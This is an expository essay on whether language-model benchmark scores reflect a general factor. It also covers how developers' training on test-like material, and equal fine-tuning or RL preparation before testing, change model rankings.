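The largest of the early studies, *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac, used results from the Hugging Face leaderboard as of March 2024. All 66 correlations between its 12 tests were positive, ranging from 0.35 to 0.99 with a mean of 0.73, whereas people's scores on different mental tests typically correlate at 0.45 to 0.50. The general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance, compared with 40 to 50% in people. The 65.6% is lower than the 73% in the equal-correlation example partly because the final statistical model had another factor, which covered knowledge and reading.

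Ilić and Gignac had expected four narrower factors under the general one, for reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialised knowledge, based on a theory of human abilities. That model produced negative variances, which are impossible, and they could not separate reading from knowledge.

Measurement error accounts for much of the gap between models and people, but not all of it. Random error in a test weakens its correlations with other tests, and the leaderboard's tests are long and have little of it. Their median reliability, roughly the share of variance that is not error, was 0.97. Ilić and Gignac estimate that human subtests probably have a reliability of 0.75 to 0.80 in practice. Dividing a correlation by the reliability estimates the correlation that error-free tests would show, which is about 0.75 for the models and about 0.6 for people.

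The tests were also less varied than a human test battery. Nine of the twelve came from MMLU, and none involved spatial reasoning. The three composites of knowledge questions (law and ethics, health, and miscellaneous facts) correlated with one another at 0.98 or 0.99. Scores on the two history tests seemed to form two clusters, probably because some models were close to guessing and most of the rest did well. Any two tests that split models into the same two clusters will correlate strongly, even if they measure different abilities.

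Ruan and colleagues found a similarly strong first component in a more varied set of models. They analyzed 77 pretrained models from 21 families, including some trained specifically on code, and left out instruction-tuned versions. The benchmarks covered general knowledge, common sense, school arithmetic, programming and other skills. The first component explained nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three together explained about 97%.

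The first component was a weighted average of all the benchmarks. The second emphasised mathematics and coding, and the researchers called it reasoning. The third was mainly about programming. These names can mislead because each component is uncorrelated with those before it. A model that is good at everything scores high on the first component but not necessarily on the second, which is high for models that are better at mathematics and code than their general level would suggest. The programming component is probably due partly to the inclusion of models built for code, which increased the variation it describes.

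Ruan and colleagues also examined how the components relate to training compute. For model m in family f, they proposed

S ≈ θ_f log C + ν_f

where S is the model's position on a component, C is its training compute, and the two constants belong to the family. On the first component, this line fitted with an R² above 0.9 within each family they checked, so that compute accounted for more than 90% of the variance. A good fit is easier to get with so few models in most families. But the result suggests why one dimension dominates. When a developer trains a larger model by the same recipe, scores rise together, and families differ in how much general improvement they get from the same compute.

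*Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (Holm, Hansen and Nielsen, 2024) found the same pattern in Danish. It tested models on eight tasks, including questions from the Danish citizenship test and summaries of news stories. One component explained 75% of the variance, and parallel analysis kept a single factor. The abstract gives 95% for the factor, perhaps because that figure counts only the variance the tasks share. The researchers liken their factor to Spearman's general intelligence, but all eight tasks require Danish. Models with more Danish in their training text should do better on all of them, which would raise the correlations even if the tasks had nothing else in common.

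### One factor, three or eight

Studies found very different numbers of factors. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Ryan Burnell and three colleagues found three factors in HELM results and concluded that abilities "are not monolithic". They labelled the factors comprehension, which included summarising and answering questions about documents; reasoning, which included mathematics and pattern matching; and language modelling, which came mainly from tests of next-token prediction on ordinary text.

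The correlations between these factors and features of the models are informative.

| | Comprehension | Language modelling | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm of model size | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Instruction tuning | 0.23 | −0.50 | 0.44 |

Larger models did better on all three factors. Instruction-tuned models did better at reasoning but worse at predicting ordinary text, which makes sense because instruction tuning moves a model away from imitating web pages. This shift may also explain why prediction and reasoning correlated at only 0.22 in this sample, even though lower prediction error goes with higher scores among models trained with the same recipe.

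These estimates are uncertain because the sample had only 29 models and the three-factor model fit poorly, scoring 0.70 on an index where the usual standard is at least 0.90. Burnell and colleagues acknowledged this and repeated the analysis with a Bayesian method that works better for small samples, and it grouped most of the tasks in the same way.

Maimon and colleagues kept eight factors. They used Kaiser's rule, which keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above 1, and also required the factors to explain 85% of the variance. Kaiser's rule doesn't account for chance. In a table of random numbers with the same dimensions as theirs, more than a dozen eigenvalues would exceed 1. Fewer pass in real data with a few strong factors, because those factors leave less variance for the rest, but the rule is still much more lenient than parallel analysis. The 85% requirement also makes further factors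 almost inevitable. If one factor explained 75% of the variance, the researchers would have to keep more, however little each added.

| Study | Models | Tests | How the researchers chose the number | Factors kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | balance of fit and simplicity | 3 |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | fit, after parallel analysis suggested 1 | 1 general, 1 narrower |
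| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Kaiser's rule and 85% of variance | 8 |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | parallel analysis | 5 |

The rule explains only part of the differences, because the studies also used different models and tests. Even parallel analysis can choose the wrong number of factors. Ilić and Gignac found that the single factor it suggested fitted their data badly, and they cite an estimate that it chooses the wrong number about a quarter of the time.

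The factors a study reports also depend on its choice of axes. With two numbers, researchers can describe the same model as good at mathematics and poor at languages, or as average overall with a lean towards mathematics, and both descriptions reproduce its scores. They choose between such descriptions by rotating the factors, usually so that each test depends strongly on only a few of them. Rotation tends to divide a general dimension among several specific ones. If the method allows the factors to correlate, as Burnell's did, the general dimension reappears in those correlations. In Burnell's study, comprehension and reasoning correlated at 0.51. Finding three or eight factors is therefore compatible with a strong general tendency for some models to do better than others.

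When Maimon and colleagues left out 30% of the models at random, all eight factors reappeared with little change. The factors were therefore stable, but that does not show that their names are right. The researchers had language models propose the names from the tests that loaded most strongly on each factor. MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, loaded most strongly on the factor named for fine-grained entailment and token bias. MNLI and QNLI, which GLUE classes as inference tasks, ended up on different factors.

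### A common cause that is not an ability

Suppose that history and coding skills are related only because larger models are better at both. Each standardised score is 0.8 times the model's standardised size plus 0.6 times a standardised component specific to that skill. The two components are independent of size and of each other. (The squares of 0.8 and 0.6 add up to 1, so each score has a variance of 1.) Each score therefore correlates with size at 0.8, and the two scores correlate with each other at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Among models of the same size, only the skill-specific components vary, so the correlation is 0.

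If a researcher added more skills of this kind, a factor analysis would find one factor with a loading of 0.8 on every test. This result would be mathematically correct, since all the correlations have a single cause. But that cause is the size of the model, and no ability contributes to more than one test.

Spearman explained human test scores the same way, with a general ability in place of size. Scores on each test depend partly on that ability and partly on something specific to the test. The correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings on the general ability.

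Thomson's sampling account reproduces this pattern with no general ability at all. Suppose that the mind has 1,000 independent elements, and each test uses a random selection of them. One test uses 810 and another 640, so on average they share about 518. The correlation is the number shared divided by the square root of 810 × 640, or 518/720 = 0.72. In general, if the tests use shares s₁ and s₂ of the elements, the expected correlation is

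√(s₁s₂)

A single factor would give the same correlation if the loadings were √s₁ and √s₂, here 0.9 and 0.8. Spearman's general ability and Thomson's overlapping samples would therefore fit the table of correlations equally well. Under Thomson's explanation, each test would have to use about 73% of the elements to produce the average correlation of 0.73 that Ilić and Gignac found.

The explanations imply different things about training. If Thomson is right, practice on one test helps with other tests to the extent that they use the elements it strengthens. If Spearman is right, practice could improve only the part specific to the practised test, or it could strengthen the general ability and so help with every test. In the example with size, practice on one test would not help with any other.

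Ilić and Gignac named their factor artificial general ability and left open whether it reflects intelligence or achievement, meaning the results of extensive training on similar material. Their caution was sensible, but the correlations don't justify even the word "ability".

### How much of the correlation comes from size

Kearns tested the role of size directly. He used 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of BIG-bench tasks on which early models had not beaten the average human rater. They include detecting sarcasm, counting objects and keeping track of items that people swap. For each task, he fitted an S-shaped curve like Owen's, but with the number of parameters, n, in place of compute and a floor at the guessing rate, c:

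accuracy = c + (1 − c)/(1 + exp(−α(log n − β)))

Here β sets the model size at which accuracy climbs, and α sets how steeply it climbs. Kearns subtracted the curve's prediction from each model's actual score. The difference shows whether the model did better or worse than its size would suggest. He then correlated these differences between tasks.

The mean rank correlation, which compares the order of the models, fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Size therefore explains part of the pattern, but models that did unusually well for their size on one task still tended to do so on others. A few pairs of tasks became slightly negatively correlated.

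The raw correlation of 0.64 happens to match the example of history and coding, which makes it easy to see why size falls short. If size accounts for the same share R² of the variance in every task, a raw correlation of r should fall to about

(r − R²)/(1 − R²)

Model size could explain all of a correlation of 0.64 only if its R² with the scores were also 0.64. In Kearns's data, R² ranged from 0.12, for a logic puzzle about who is lying, to 0.52, for a task about humorous edits to the names of films and bands. With an R² of 0.31, controlling for size would reduce the correlation from 0.64 to 0.48, which matches the observed value.

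Kearns nevertheless calls the general factor illusory and argues that it is best explained as a proxy for scale. In an ordinary factor analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the tasks share, and the logarithm of model size accounted for 47% of the variation in that factor. When he rescaled the scores to follow the S-shaped curve and added size to the analysis, three factors replaced the dominant one, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14%. Adding size made the fit slightly worse by absolute measures but better by measures that weigh fit against complexity.

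This evidence does not fully support the conclusion. Rescaling the scores without adding size produced almost the same division, with 41%, 37% and 14%. The dominant factor broke up because Kearns changed the scale of the scores, and adding size had little effect. Size also explained less than half of the variation in the original factor.

Kearns's prediction experiment supports the same conclusion. He held out one task at a time, used the other 18 to estimate each model's abilities, and predicted the best scores on the held-out task from a curve fitted to the rest. The average squared error was 1.16 with his own model and 1.47 with principal components, a difference that was not statistically significant. It was 3.56 with size alone. A model's results on other tasks evidently provide a lot of useful information beyond its size.

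The remaining correlation of 0.48 need not come from a shared ability either. Parameter count is a poor measure of scale, because models of the same size may have trained on very different amounts of text. Chinchilla, for example, trained on more text than the much larger Gopher and beat it. An analysis that controlled only for parameters would not attribute that advantage to scale. Better data and better training methods could also raise many scores at once. So could skill with multiple-choice questions, the format of every task in Kearns's data. Controlling for compute and data as well would probably leave a smaller correlation, but nobody had the necessary figures for thousands of public models.

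Model size may also explain why tasks fall into groups. Kearns's three main factors rise at successively larger model sizes. The first involves simple counting and parsing, the second sarcasm and some logical steps, and the third keeping track of changes over many steps. Kearns sees these as distinct abilities, but they might instead reflect differences in difficulty, because tasks that start to improve at the same size will correlate more strongly with one another than with easier or harder tasks.

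### Which models count as separate cases

Correlations between benchmarks depend on which models are included, and most entries on the Hugging Face leaderboard were not independent projects. Anyone could take a published model, fine-tune it or merge it with another, and submit the result as a new entry. Suppose a leaderboard has 500 entries, made up of 100 slightly altered copies of each of five base models. Its correlations depend almost entirely on how those five models compare, so standard formulas would make them look far more certain than they are. On a real leaderboard, the copies could also raise or lower the correlations, depending on which base models people copied most.

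Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models and removed near-duplicates by grouping models with similar scores, which left 2,680. They then dropped 264 that had disappeared from the site and one that appeared twice under almost the same name, leaving 2,415. Finally, they treated models as too similar if they had the same number of parameters and names no more than 20 single-character edits apart, which cut the sample to 591. The results were much the same with all 2,415 models and with an intermediate sample of 1,599, so near-duplicates with similar names probably did not create the general factor. However, two models with quite different names may still derive from the same pretrained model, and this filter would keep both. Even in Burnell's sample, 17 of the 29 models came from two developers, OpenAI and Cohere. Ruan and colleagues had fewer models than the leaderboard studies, but theirs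 were more varied because they included only pretrained models.

The range of sizes matters even more. In Burnell's sample, the largest model had about 1,300 times as many parameters as the smallest. If we halve the spread in size in the history and coding example and keep everything else the same, the part of each score's variance that comes from size falls from 0.64 to 0.16, and the correlation falls from 0.64 to 0.16/(0.16 + 0.36), or 0.31. Doubling the original spread would raise the correlation to 0.88, even though the relation between the skills is the same in all three populations.

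The higher correlation among models (0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 among people) therefore does not show that models' abilities are more unified. No group of people varies nearly as much as these models, which range from one barely above guessing to one trained on a large part of the web. A general factor from such a mixed group is also little help in choosing between two leading models of similar size.

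Kearns gives two more reasons to doubt that models form a stable population. Developers may release only the models that did well in their own tests, which distorts the sample. The field also changes much faster than human abilities do, so a factor that describes one year's models may not describe the next year's. The leaderboard he used stopped accepting entries in March 2025. Its creators judged it obsolete because its benchmarks did not measure models' growing abilities to reason and act as agents.

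## From late 2023: training shaped by the tests

A score depends partly on how much a model was trained on the kind of question in the test, and leaderboards don't record this. With GLUE, everyone at least fine-tuned on the same examples. Later developers each chose their own training text, and from late 2023 they began to mention in their technical reports choices that brought training closer to the benchmarks.

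### Four practices

Contamination occurs when a benchmark's questions or answers appear in the training data. It often happens by accident, as when portions of BIG-bench ended up in GPT-4's training data, and researchers expect developers to look for it and disclose it. It is misconduct to deliberately train on the test questions and report the score as if the model had never seen them.

One way to measure the effect is to write new questions that closely match the old ones. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) describes how Scale AI did this for GSM-8K, the set of school arithmetic problems, by writing about 1,200 new problems called GSM1k. Some models scored up to 13 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM-8K (later revised to 8 points), but the leading models showed little sign of a drop. Memorisation had probably inflated some scores,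 although even the affected models could solve many of the new problems.

Selective reporting means publishing favourable results and leaving out others, and a mild form of it is routine. Deveci and Ataman (2025), in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, collected the scores that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had published for their own models on 52 benchmarks. Once a developer's models did well on a benchmark, the developer tended to report it less or not at all for later models. It makes sense to drop a test that no longer distinguishes between models, but this leaves few benchmarks for comparing all three developers' models.

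Testing many versions and publishing only the best result is harder to defend. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that Meta privately tested 27 variants on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous answers, before it released Llama 4. If the variants were equally good, chance alone would make the best score about two standard errors too high on average. The variants may have differed in quality, in which case private testing would also have helped Meta find a better model. LMArena, which runs the site, replied that it invites all developers to submit more models for testing and that the paper contained errors.

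Developers also choose pretraining data by its effect on benchmarks, which is ordinary engineering. They train models on different mixtures of text and keep the mixture that scores best. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) reports that Google did this for Gemma and Meta did it for Llama 3.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues treat this as an indirect form of training on the test task, which means using knowledge of a benchmark's kind of task during training without using its actual test questions. Other developers trained on the test task more directly. The developers of Qwen 1.5 and OLMo 1.7 put instruction-tuning data into the pretraining text, and the developers of StableLM 2 rewrote some of their text to look more like question answering. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues do not consider any of this malpractice, which seems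 reasonable, since people want models that answer questions. But it makes a model's score hard to compare with the score of a model that had less of this training.

### Newer and older models at equal compute

To find out how much this matters, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 base models, meaning pretrained models without separate instruction tuning. The models had between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. The researchers estimated each model's training compute from its parameters and tokens, and compared models from before and after November 2023 with this formula:

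A = α·max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

A is the model's accuracy, from 0 to 1, and C is its pretraining compute. The accuracy expected from guessing is r, which is 0.25 on MMLU. The constant c is the compute, on a logarithmic scale, at which models begin to do better than guessing. The max term is zero below c, and above it accuracy rises by α for each unit of log C. N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so θ is the average advantage of newer models at the same compute. The formula leaves out random variation between models.

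Suppose that α is 0.2 for each tenfold increase in compute, c corresponds to 10²² FLOP, and θ is 0.07. An older model trained with 10²³ FLOP would then score 45% on MMLU, and a newer model trained with the same compute would score 52%. The older model would need about 2.2 times as much compute to reach 52%.

In the actual fit, newer models were 7.3 points ahead on MMLU and 19.1 points ahead on GSM-8K. Further tests were needed to tell whether these large gaps meant that developers had become much better at turning compute into ability.

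The researchers then fine-tuned all 56 models on the same data. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from the training sets of other benchmarks. For GSM-8K, they used about 600,000 mathematics problems from two public collections. Each model went through the data three times, which took very little compute compared with pretraining. Afterwards, the two groups differed by about 0.5 points on each benchmark, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The older models had gained far more from fine-tuning, and some that had scored near chance improved by more than 10 points.

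To check their explanation, the researchers created a gap of the same kind. They fine-tuned copies of the older models on the task data and compared them with the originals. The sizes of the gaps, in percentage points, were:

| Comparison | MMLU | GSM-8K |
|---|---|---|
| Newer and older models | 7.3 | 19.1 |
| The same, after equal fine-tuning | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Older models with and without practice | 8.6 | 22.3 |
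| The same, after equal fine-tuning | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Training on the test task alone therefore produced a slightly larger gap than the one between newer and older models. This makes sense if some of the newer models had not had that training.

The choice of November 2023 as the cutoff matters little, since cutoffs in September 2023 and January 2024 gave similar results. When models were split by language instead, those trained on both English and Chinese text scored 9 points higher than mainly English ones on MMLU and 12 points higher on GSM-8K, and these gaps also disappeared after equal fine-tuning. Language probably had little to do with the gaps, as developers who used both languages may have included more practice material.

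Rankings changed too. On GSM-8K, models moved an average of 7.7 places out of 56, and one moved 21. Among the Qwen 1.5, Llama 2 and Pythia families, Qwen 1.5 looked best before fine-tuning, and every Pythia model scored no better than chance. Afterwards, all three families scored about as well as their compute would suggest. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that training on the test task may be the main reason some families improved more than others from the same compute in Ruan and colleagues' analysis.

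Newer models still had a practical advantage. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters roughly matched Llama 2 with 70 billion. Both took similar amounts of pretraining compute, because Meta trained the smaller model on far more text, but the smaller model is much cheaper to run.

### The same questions in a different form

The newer models might have done better on MMLU because they had memorised its answers. To test this, the researchers turned to ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, which cover school science and everyday situations. Testers usually score both by the probability of each answer as a continuation of the question, whereas on MMLU the model chooses a letter. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested the models on ARC and HellaSwag in both forms, and tested them on MMLU without the lettered options. The gaps between newer and older models, in percentage points, were:

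| Benchmark | Answers as continuations | Lettered options | Lettered options, after equal fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |
| MMLU | 0.8 | 7.3 | 0.5 |

A model that had memorised the answers to ARC should do well in either form. But newer models had an advantage only when they had to choose a letter, which suggests that, at the same compute, they were better at multiple-choice questions but did not know more. The experiment doesn't completely rule out memorisation, since a model may have memorised the questions together with their lettered options.

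Results on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, make it even less likely that memorisation is the main explanation. Its creators restrict access to the questions to keep them out of training data. Newer models were still 1.4 points ahead at equal compute, and fine-tuning on other multiple-choice questions cut the gap to 0.2. Developers can still train models on the test task without having the test questions.

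The adjustment worked less well on some benchmarks. On MMLU-Pro, the gap fell only from 3.6 points to 2.4, and on the hardest MATH problems from 1.6 to 1.3. MMLU-Pro has ten options per question, while most questions in the fine-tuning data had four. When the researchers removed six wrong options from each MMLU-Pro question, fine-tuning reduced the gap from 4.9 points to 1.6, which was no longer statistically significant. The fine-tuning may have been a poor match for these tests, but newer models may also have had some real advantage on them.

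GSM-8K needs a different interpretation from MMLU because a model trained on 600,000 mathematics problems probably learns some mathematics as well as the answer format. The newer models may really have been better at school arithmetic before the adjustment. But older models could reach the same level with modest training, so a high GSM-8K score was not good evidence of a general advantage.

### Practice and apparent emergence

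The same experiments are also relevant to the dispute over abilities that appear suddenly with scale. On MMLU, older models trained with less than about 10²² FLOP scored near chance, and scores rose quickly above that level. The researchers tested these models again at several points during fine-tuning. They estimated the compute at which scores began to rise and how well a straight line against the logarithm of compute fitted the scores.

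| Practice questions | Compute at which MMLU scores rise | R² of a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | 0.63 |
| 6,400 | 5.6 × 10²¹ FLOP | 0.80 |
| 16,000 | 1.1 × 10²¹ FLOP | 0.91 |
| 64,000 | 5.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 0.95 |

After training on 64,000 practice questions, models could beat guessing with about a twenty-third of the compute needed without practice. On GSM-8K, 320,000 examples lowered the compute threshold by a factor of about 17. Small models evidently had some relevant knowledge that the test had not detected, although on GSM-8K they may have learned part of it from the practice examples.

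At least part of this jump on MMLU came from models learning to choose between lettered options, which a change of metric cannot correct for. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, like Du and colleagues, still found the jump when they used the Brier score, so all-or-nothing scoring does not fully explain it. The curve was much smoother when they scored the answers as continuations.

### Pretraining text that matches the tests

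Those comparisons rely on models that differed in many ways. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a more controlled experiment, in which researchers trained over 500 models and chose their text by its similarity to benchmarks. Their method has three steps:

1. A network converts benchmark examples and a sample of 10 million web documents into lists of numbers, so that texts with similar content get similar numbers.
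2. Each benchmark example ranks the documents by similarity. A document's score depends on the best rank it gets from any example.
3. A simple classifier learns to predict which documents score highly and applies this to the whole collection. The researchers usually keep the top 10% of the text.

Researchers selected training data using examples from the benchmarks' training sets and, for one of their two text collections, removed documents that overlapped with the test questions. On ten standard benchmarks, this selection matched the performance of strong existing methods with 1.8 to 2.8 times less compute.

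In part of the experiment, the researchers targeted one benchmark at a time. Every model in the next table has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 140 billion tokens.

| Benchmark targeted | MMLU | LAMBADA | PIQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 53.0 | 59.2 | 74.1 | 25.3 |
| LAMBADA | 26.2 | 75.5 | 74.4 | 25.5 |
| PIQA | 27.0 | 65.0 | 82.6 | 17.3 |
| TriviaQA | 42.2 | 67.0 | 75.1 | 48.8 |
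| All ten | 48.9 | 74.0 | 81.3 | 40.4 |

The model trained on text resembling LAMBADA, which tests predicting the last word of a passage, scored barely above chance on MMLU. Across the ten models with a single target, LAMBADA and MMLU scores correlate at −0.71. Most pairs of benchmarks had strong positive correlations among models that differed mainly in size. These models had the same size and amount of training text and differed only in the choice of text, so two tests could correlate negatively.

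Some gains carried over to other benchmarks. Targeting ARC-Easy, a set of easier science questions, raised the MMLU score to 48.1. Targeting all ten benchmarks at once produced a model that performed well across those ten.

The researchers then tested larger training runs, with 1.4 trillion tokens, on a separate set of 39 benchmarks:

| Text selection | Ten standard benchmarks | 39 other benchmarks |
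|---|---|---|
| Similar to the ten | 66.5 | 44.2 |
| Similar to the 39 | 65.0 | 46.4 |
| Existing method | 64.8 | 46.3 |

Of these three models, the one that scored best on the ten standard tests scored worst on the others. The differences were only about two points, but the order also reversed on a second collection of web text. Training on text similar to a wide range of benchmarks avoided most of the drop on other tests, and scores on unseen tasks improved as the researchers added more targets.

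The existing method in the table also targets benchmarks, though indirectly. It uses a classifier to find web pages that resemble two collections of explanations and instruction data. Its developers chose these collections after testing candidates against benchmarks.

Contamination had almost no effect in this experiment. Removing documents that overlapped with the test questions lowered the average score from 62.5 to 62.3. Choosing text by its similarity to the test questions worked about as well as choosing it by its similarity to the training questions (62.4 and 62.3). The gain came from text on similar topics, which a search for copied questions would not detect.

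### Equal preparation across 24 benchmarks

If uneven practice makes benchmarks rank models differently, equal practice should make the rankings more similar. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt tested this in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2026), using 61 models of up to 14 billion parameters from six families. They chose 24 benchmarks with at least 1,000 training examples each, covering language, common sense, science, mathematics and medicine.

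The researchers fine-tuned every model separately for each benchmark, which produced 1,464 fine-tuned models. They trained each one for five passes at three learning rates and kept the version that did best on a separate set of questions. They then compared the models' rankings before and after fine-tuning. They called a model's performance after fine-tuning its potential, to distinguish it from what the model can do as released.

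They measured agreement between benchmarks with Kendall's τ. If there are no ties, τ is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. The average τ rose from 0.52 to 0.76, so the share of model pairs ranked in opposite orders fell from 24% to 12%. Agreement increased for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

Before the preparation, even related tests often ranked the models differently. With it, τ between the two mathematics benchmarks rose from 0.55 to 0.84. For Natural Questions, the set of factual questions on which GPT-2 had done badly, the average τ with all other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74.

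The first principal component accounted for 70% of the variance before preparation and 86% after it. Among the Qwen models, its share rose from 74% to 93%. Ruan and colleagues had interpreted the smaller components as reasoning and programming skills, but these components may partly reflect differences in preparation.

The preparation also strengthened the link between prediction error and benchmark scores. Zhang and colleagues tested how well the models predicted Wikipedia articles, scientific papers and forum posts from 2025, which no model could have seen. The average τ between rankings by prediction error and rankings by benchmark score rose from 0.48 to 0.74. For base models, even the rankings by prediction error before fine-tuning agreed with the benchmark rankings after it, with a τ of 0.78. This is good evidence that fine-tuning revealed differences that arose in pretraining rather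 than simply creating a new common skill. For instruction-tuned models the τ was only 0.51, probably because instruction tuning makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text.

Fine-tuning may remove other causes of disagreement between benchmarks besides uneven practice. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity tests, compared two benchmarks in which models rate the severity of software vulnerabilities. The benchmarks ranked the same ten models quite differently (τ = 0.29), and they used different rules to extract and score the answers. A fine-tuned model learns the answer format of a particular test, so such rules should lower its score less.

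The renewed agreement suggests that the general factor persisted when developers began to train for tests, although uneven practice partly hid it. A score still helps predict performance on other tasks, but mainly after all the models have had the same preparation. For models as released, a higher score on one benchmark is weaker evidence of a higher score on another.

This does not show that one ability produces all the scores. In the earlier example, model size alone gave history and coding scores a correlation of 0.64, and the other 0.36 of each score's variance was specific to one skill. If equal practice halved that skill-specific variance, the correlation would rise to 0.64/0.82, or 0.78, still without any shared ability. Zhang and colleagues' models range from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and the first component of the models' scores does rise with training compute. The researchers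 also dropped six benchmarks on which fine-tuning gave anomalous results, such as no improvement for more than a fifth of the models. Dropping them may have made the remaining benchmarks correlate more strongly.

### Preparation by reinforcement learning

Supervised fine-tuning needs suitable training examples, which many benchmarks don't include. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) instead prepares models with reinforcement learning, in two stages. First, the model trains on a single question with a known answer to learn what kind of response the test requires. It then trains on the benchmark's own questions without the correct answers. It generates 32 responses to each question, and those that match the most common answer are rewarded.

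This works only if the most common answer is right often enough. When the researchers skipped the first stage on a test of medical diagnosis, one small model learned to answer "appendicitis" in 99.93% of its responses and scored 25%.

Wang and Heckel applied the method to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model trained for mathematics, and to versions of it that other researchers had trained further to improve their reasoning. By then, reinforcement learning had become a major stage of training for such models. In the published results, the further-trained versions scored about 27 points higher than the base model on average. After every model received the same preparation, the gap nearly vanished, and the base model beat several of the others.

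On 500 MATH problems, the base version of a small Llama model scored 0.6% and a version trained with reinforcement learning scored 50.0%. After preparation, they scored 40.5% and 46.3%. Because the base version improved so much with so little help, it probably could already do much of the necessary mathematics and had failed at something simpler, such as giving its answer in the required form.

However, the published scores came from the original papers, which may have used different testing conditions. This could be why the further-trained Llama model scored lower after preparation than before. The researchers also limited responses to 3,072 tokens, which may have lowered the scores of models that reason at greater length. The 27 points therefore don't measure the effect of practice alone.

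Some advantages remained after equal preparation. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which was trained on a stronger model's written solutions, still outperformed the base model. Wang and Heckel conclude that learning from a strong teacher can improve reasoning beyond familiarity with the task. Equal preparation can therefore help distinguish lasting improvements from those that a little practice can reproduce.

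Wang and Heckel checked whether training on test questions without the answers is another kind of contamination. They trained models this way on 250 of the MATH problems, then compared scores on those problems with scores on another 250. The scores were nearly the same, so the models had learned the type of problem and not just those particular questions.

### The costs and limits of equal preparation

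Both methods require permission to train the model, which many commercial developers do not readily give, so the results come from models with public parameters, most of them fairly small. Nobody knows whether equal preparation would narrow the gaps between the leading commercial models as much. Zhang and colleagues argue that developers should make fine-tuning easier, but evaluators cannot require it.

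The choice of practice material can also change scores as much as the differences that the practice is supposed to remove. Wang and Heckel fine-tuned one base model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four public collections of reasoning problems, and its MATH score varied by more than 16 points depending on the collection. Their own method uses a single worked question, and the choice of question changed the score by less than one point. But the method relies on a majority vote, which is a poor guide to whether a program is correct, so it is not suitable for coding tests.

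Preparation also takes time. For one small model on GSM-8K, ordinary testing took 19 minutes. Preparing the model with reinforcement learning and then testing it took 6.6 times as long, and using supervised fine-tuning instead took 32 times as long. Zhang and colleagues reply that evaluators would need fewer benchmarks if the rankings agreed.

A more basic objection is that most people use a model without preparing it first. On the medical test, preparation raised the score of Google's Gemma-3-1B from 21.9% to 42.3%. The higher score is relevant to a hospital that plans to train its own version, but a doctor who just types in a case is using the model that scored 21.9%. Training that makes a model easier to use helps that doctor, even if it adds no knowledge. Zhang and colleagues accept this and recommend publishing scores from both before and after preparation.

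## From late 2024: reinforcement learning on chosen tasks

In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained with large-scale reinforcement learning to write a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1's accuracy on a mathematics contest rose smoothly with more of this training and with more time spent on each problem. Training GPT-4 on human feedback after pretraining had hardly changed its average score on exam questions, but o1's reinforcement learning, also done after pretraining, produced large gains.

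### How the training works

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses tasks whose results a computer can check. OpenAI has not published its procedure, but academic groups have described their own. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) built a public collection of such tasks, and their paper, *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, shows the usual steps.

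1. Choose tasks. They gathered 684,900 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic, simulation (working out what a piece of code does without running it) and reading tables. After removing duplicates and faulty items, they had a weak model and a strong model try each problem 16 times. They dropped problems that the weak model solved at least 15 times, because these had little left to teach. They also dropped problems that the strong model never solved, and those that the weak model solved more often than the strong one, which usually had a wrong answer in the key. This left 91,900.
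2. Sample attempts. The model writes several answers to the same problem, with some randomness so that they differ.
3. Check the results. For most subjects, a program extracts the final answer and compares it with the key. For programming, it runs the code and requires every test to pass. For science, where correct answers can be worded in many ways, a small language model judges whether the answer matches. The reward is 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for any other.
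4. Reinforce the successes. The procedure makes the tokens of successful attempts more probable and those of failed attempts less probable.

A common method for the last step, called GRPO, compares each attempt with the others on the same problem. If attempt i earns the reward rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r)/(standard deviation of r)

Suppose two of eight attempts succeed. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure has an advantage of −0.58. The update raises the probability of every token in a successful attempt, including any wrong turns, and lowers the probability of every token in a failed one. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem, so the choice of difficulty matters a lot.

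Developers did not choose tasks in this way for pretraining. They filtered and mixed the text, but a large web crawl still covered tax law, gardening and thousands of other subjects that nobody had picked out. Reinforcement learning covers a subject only if someone supplies problems and a way to check the answers. That favours mathematics and programming, which made up 79% of the problems that Cheng and colleagues kept. They cut the science problems from 232,000 to 3,600, partly because the science data and checker were less reliable.

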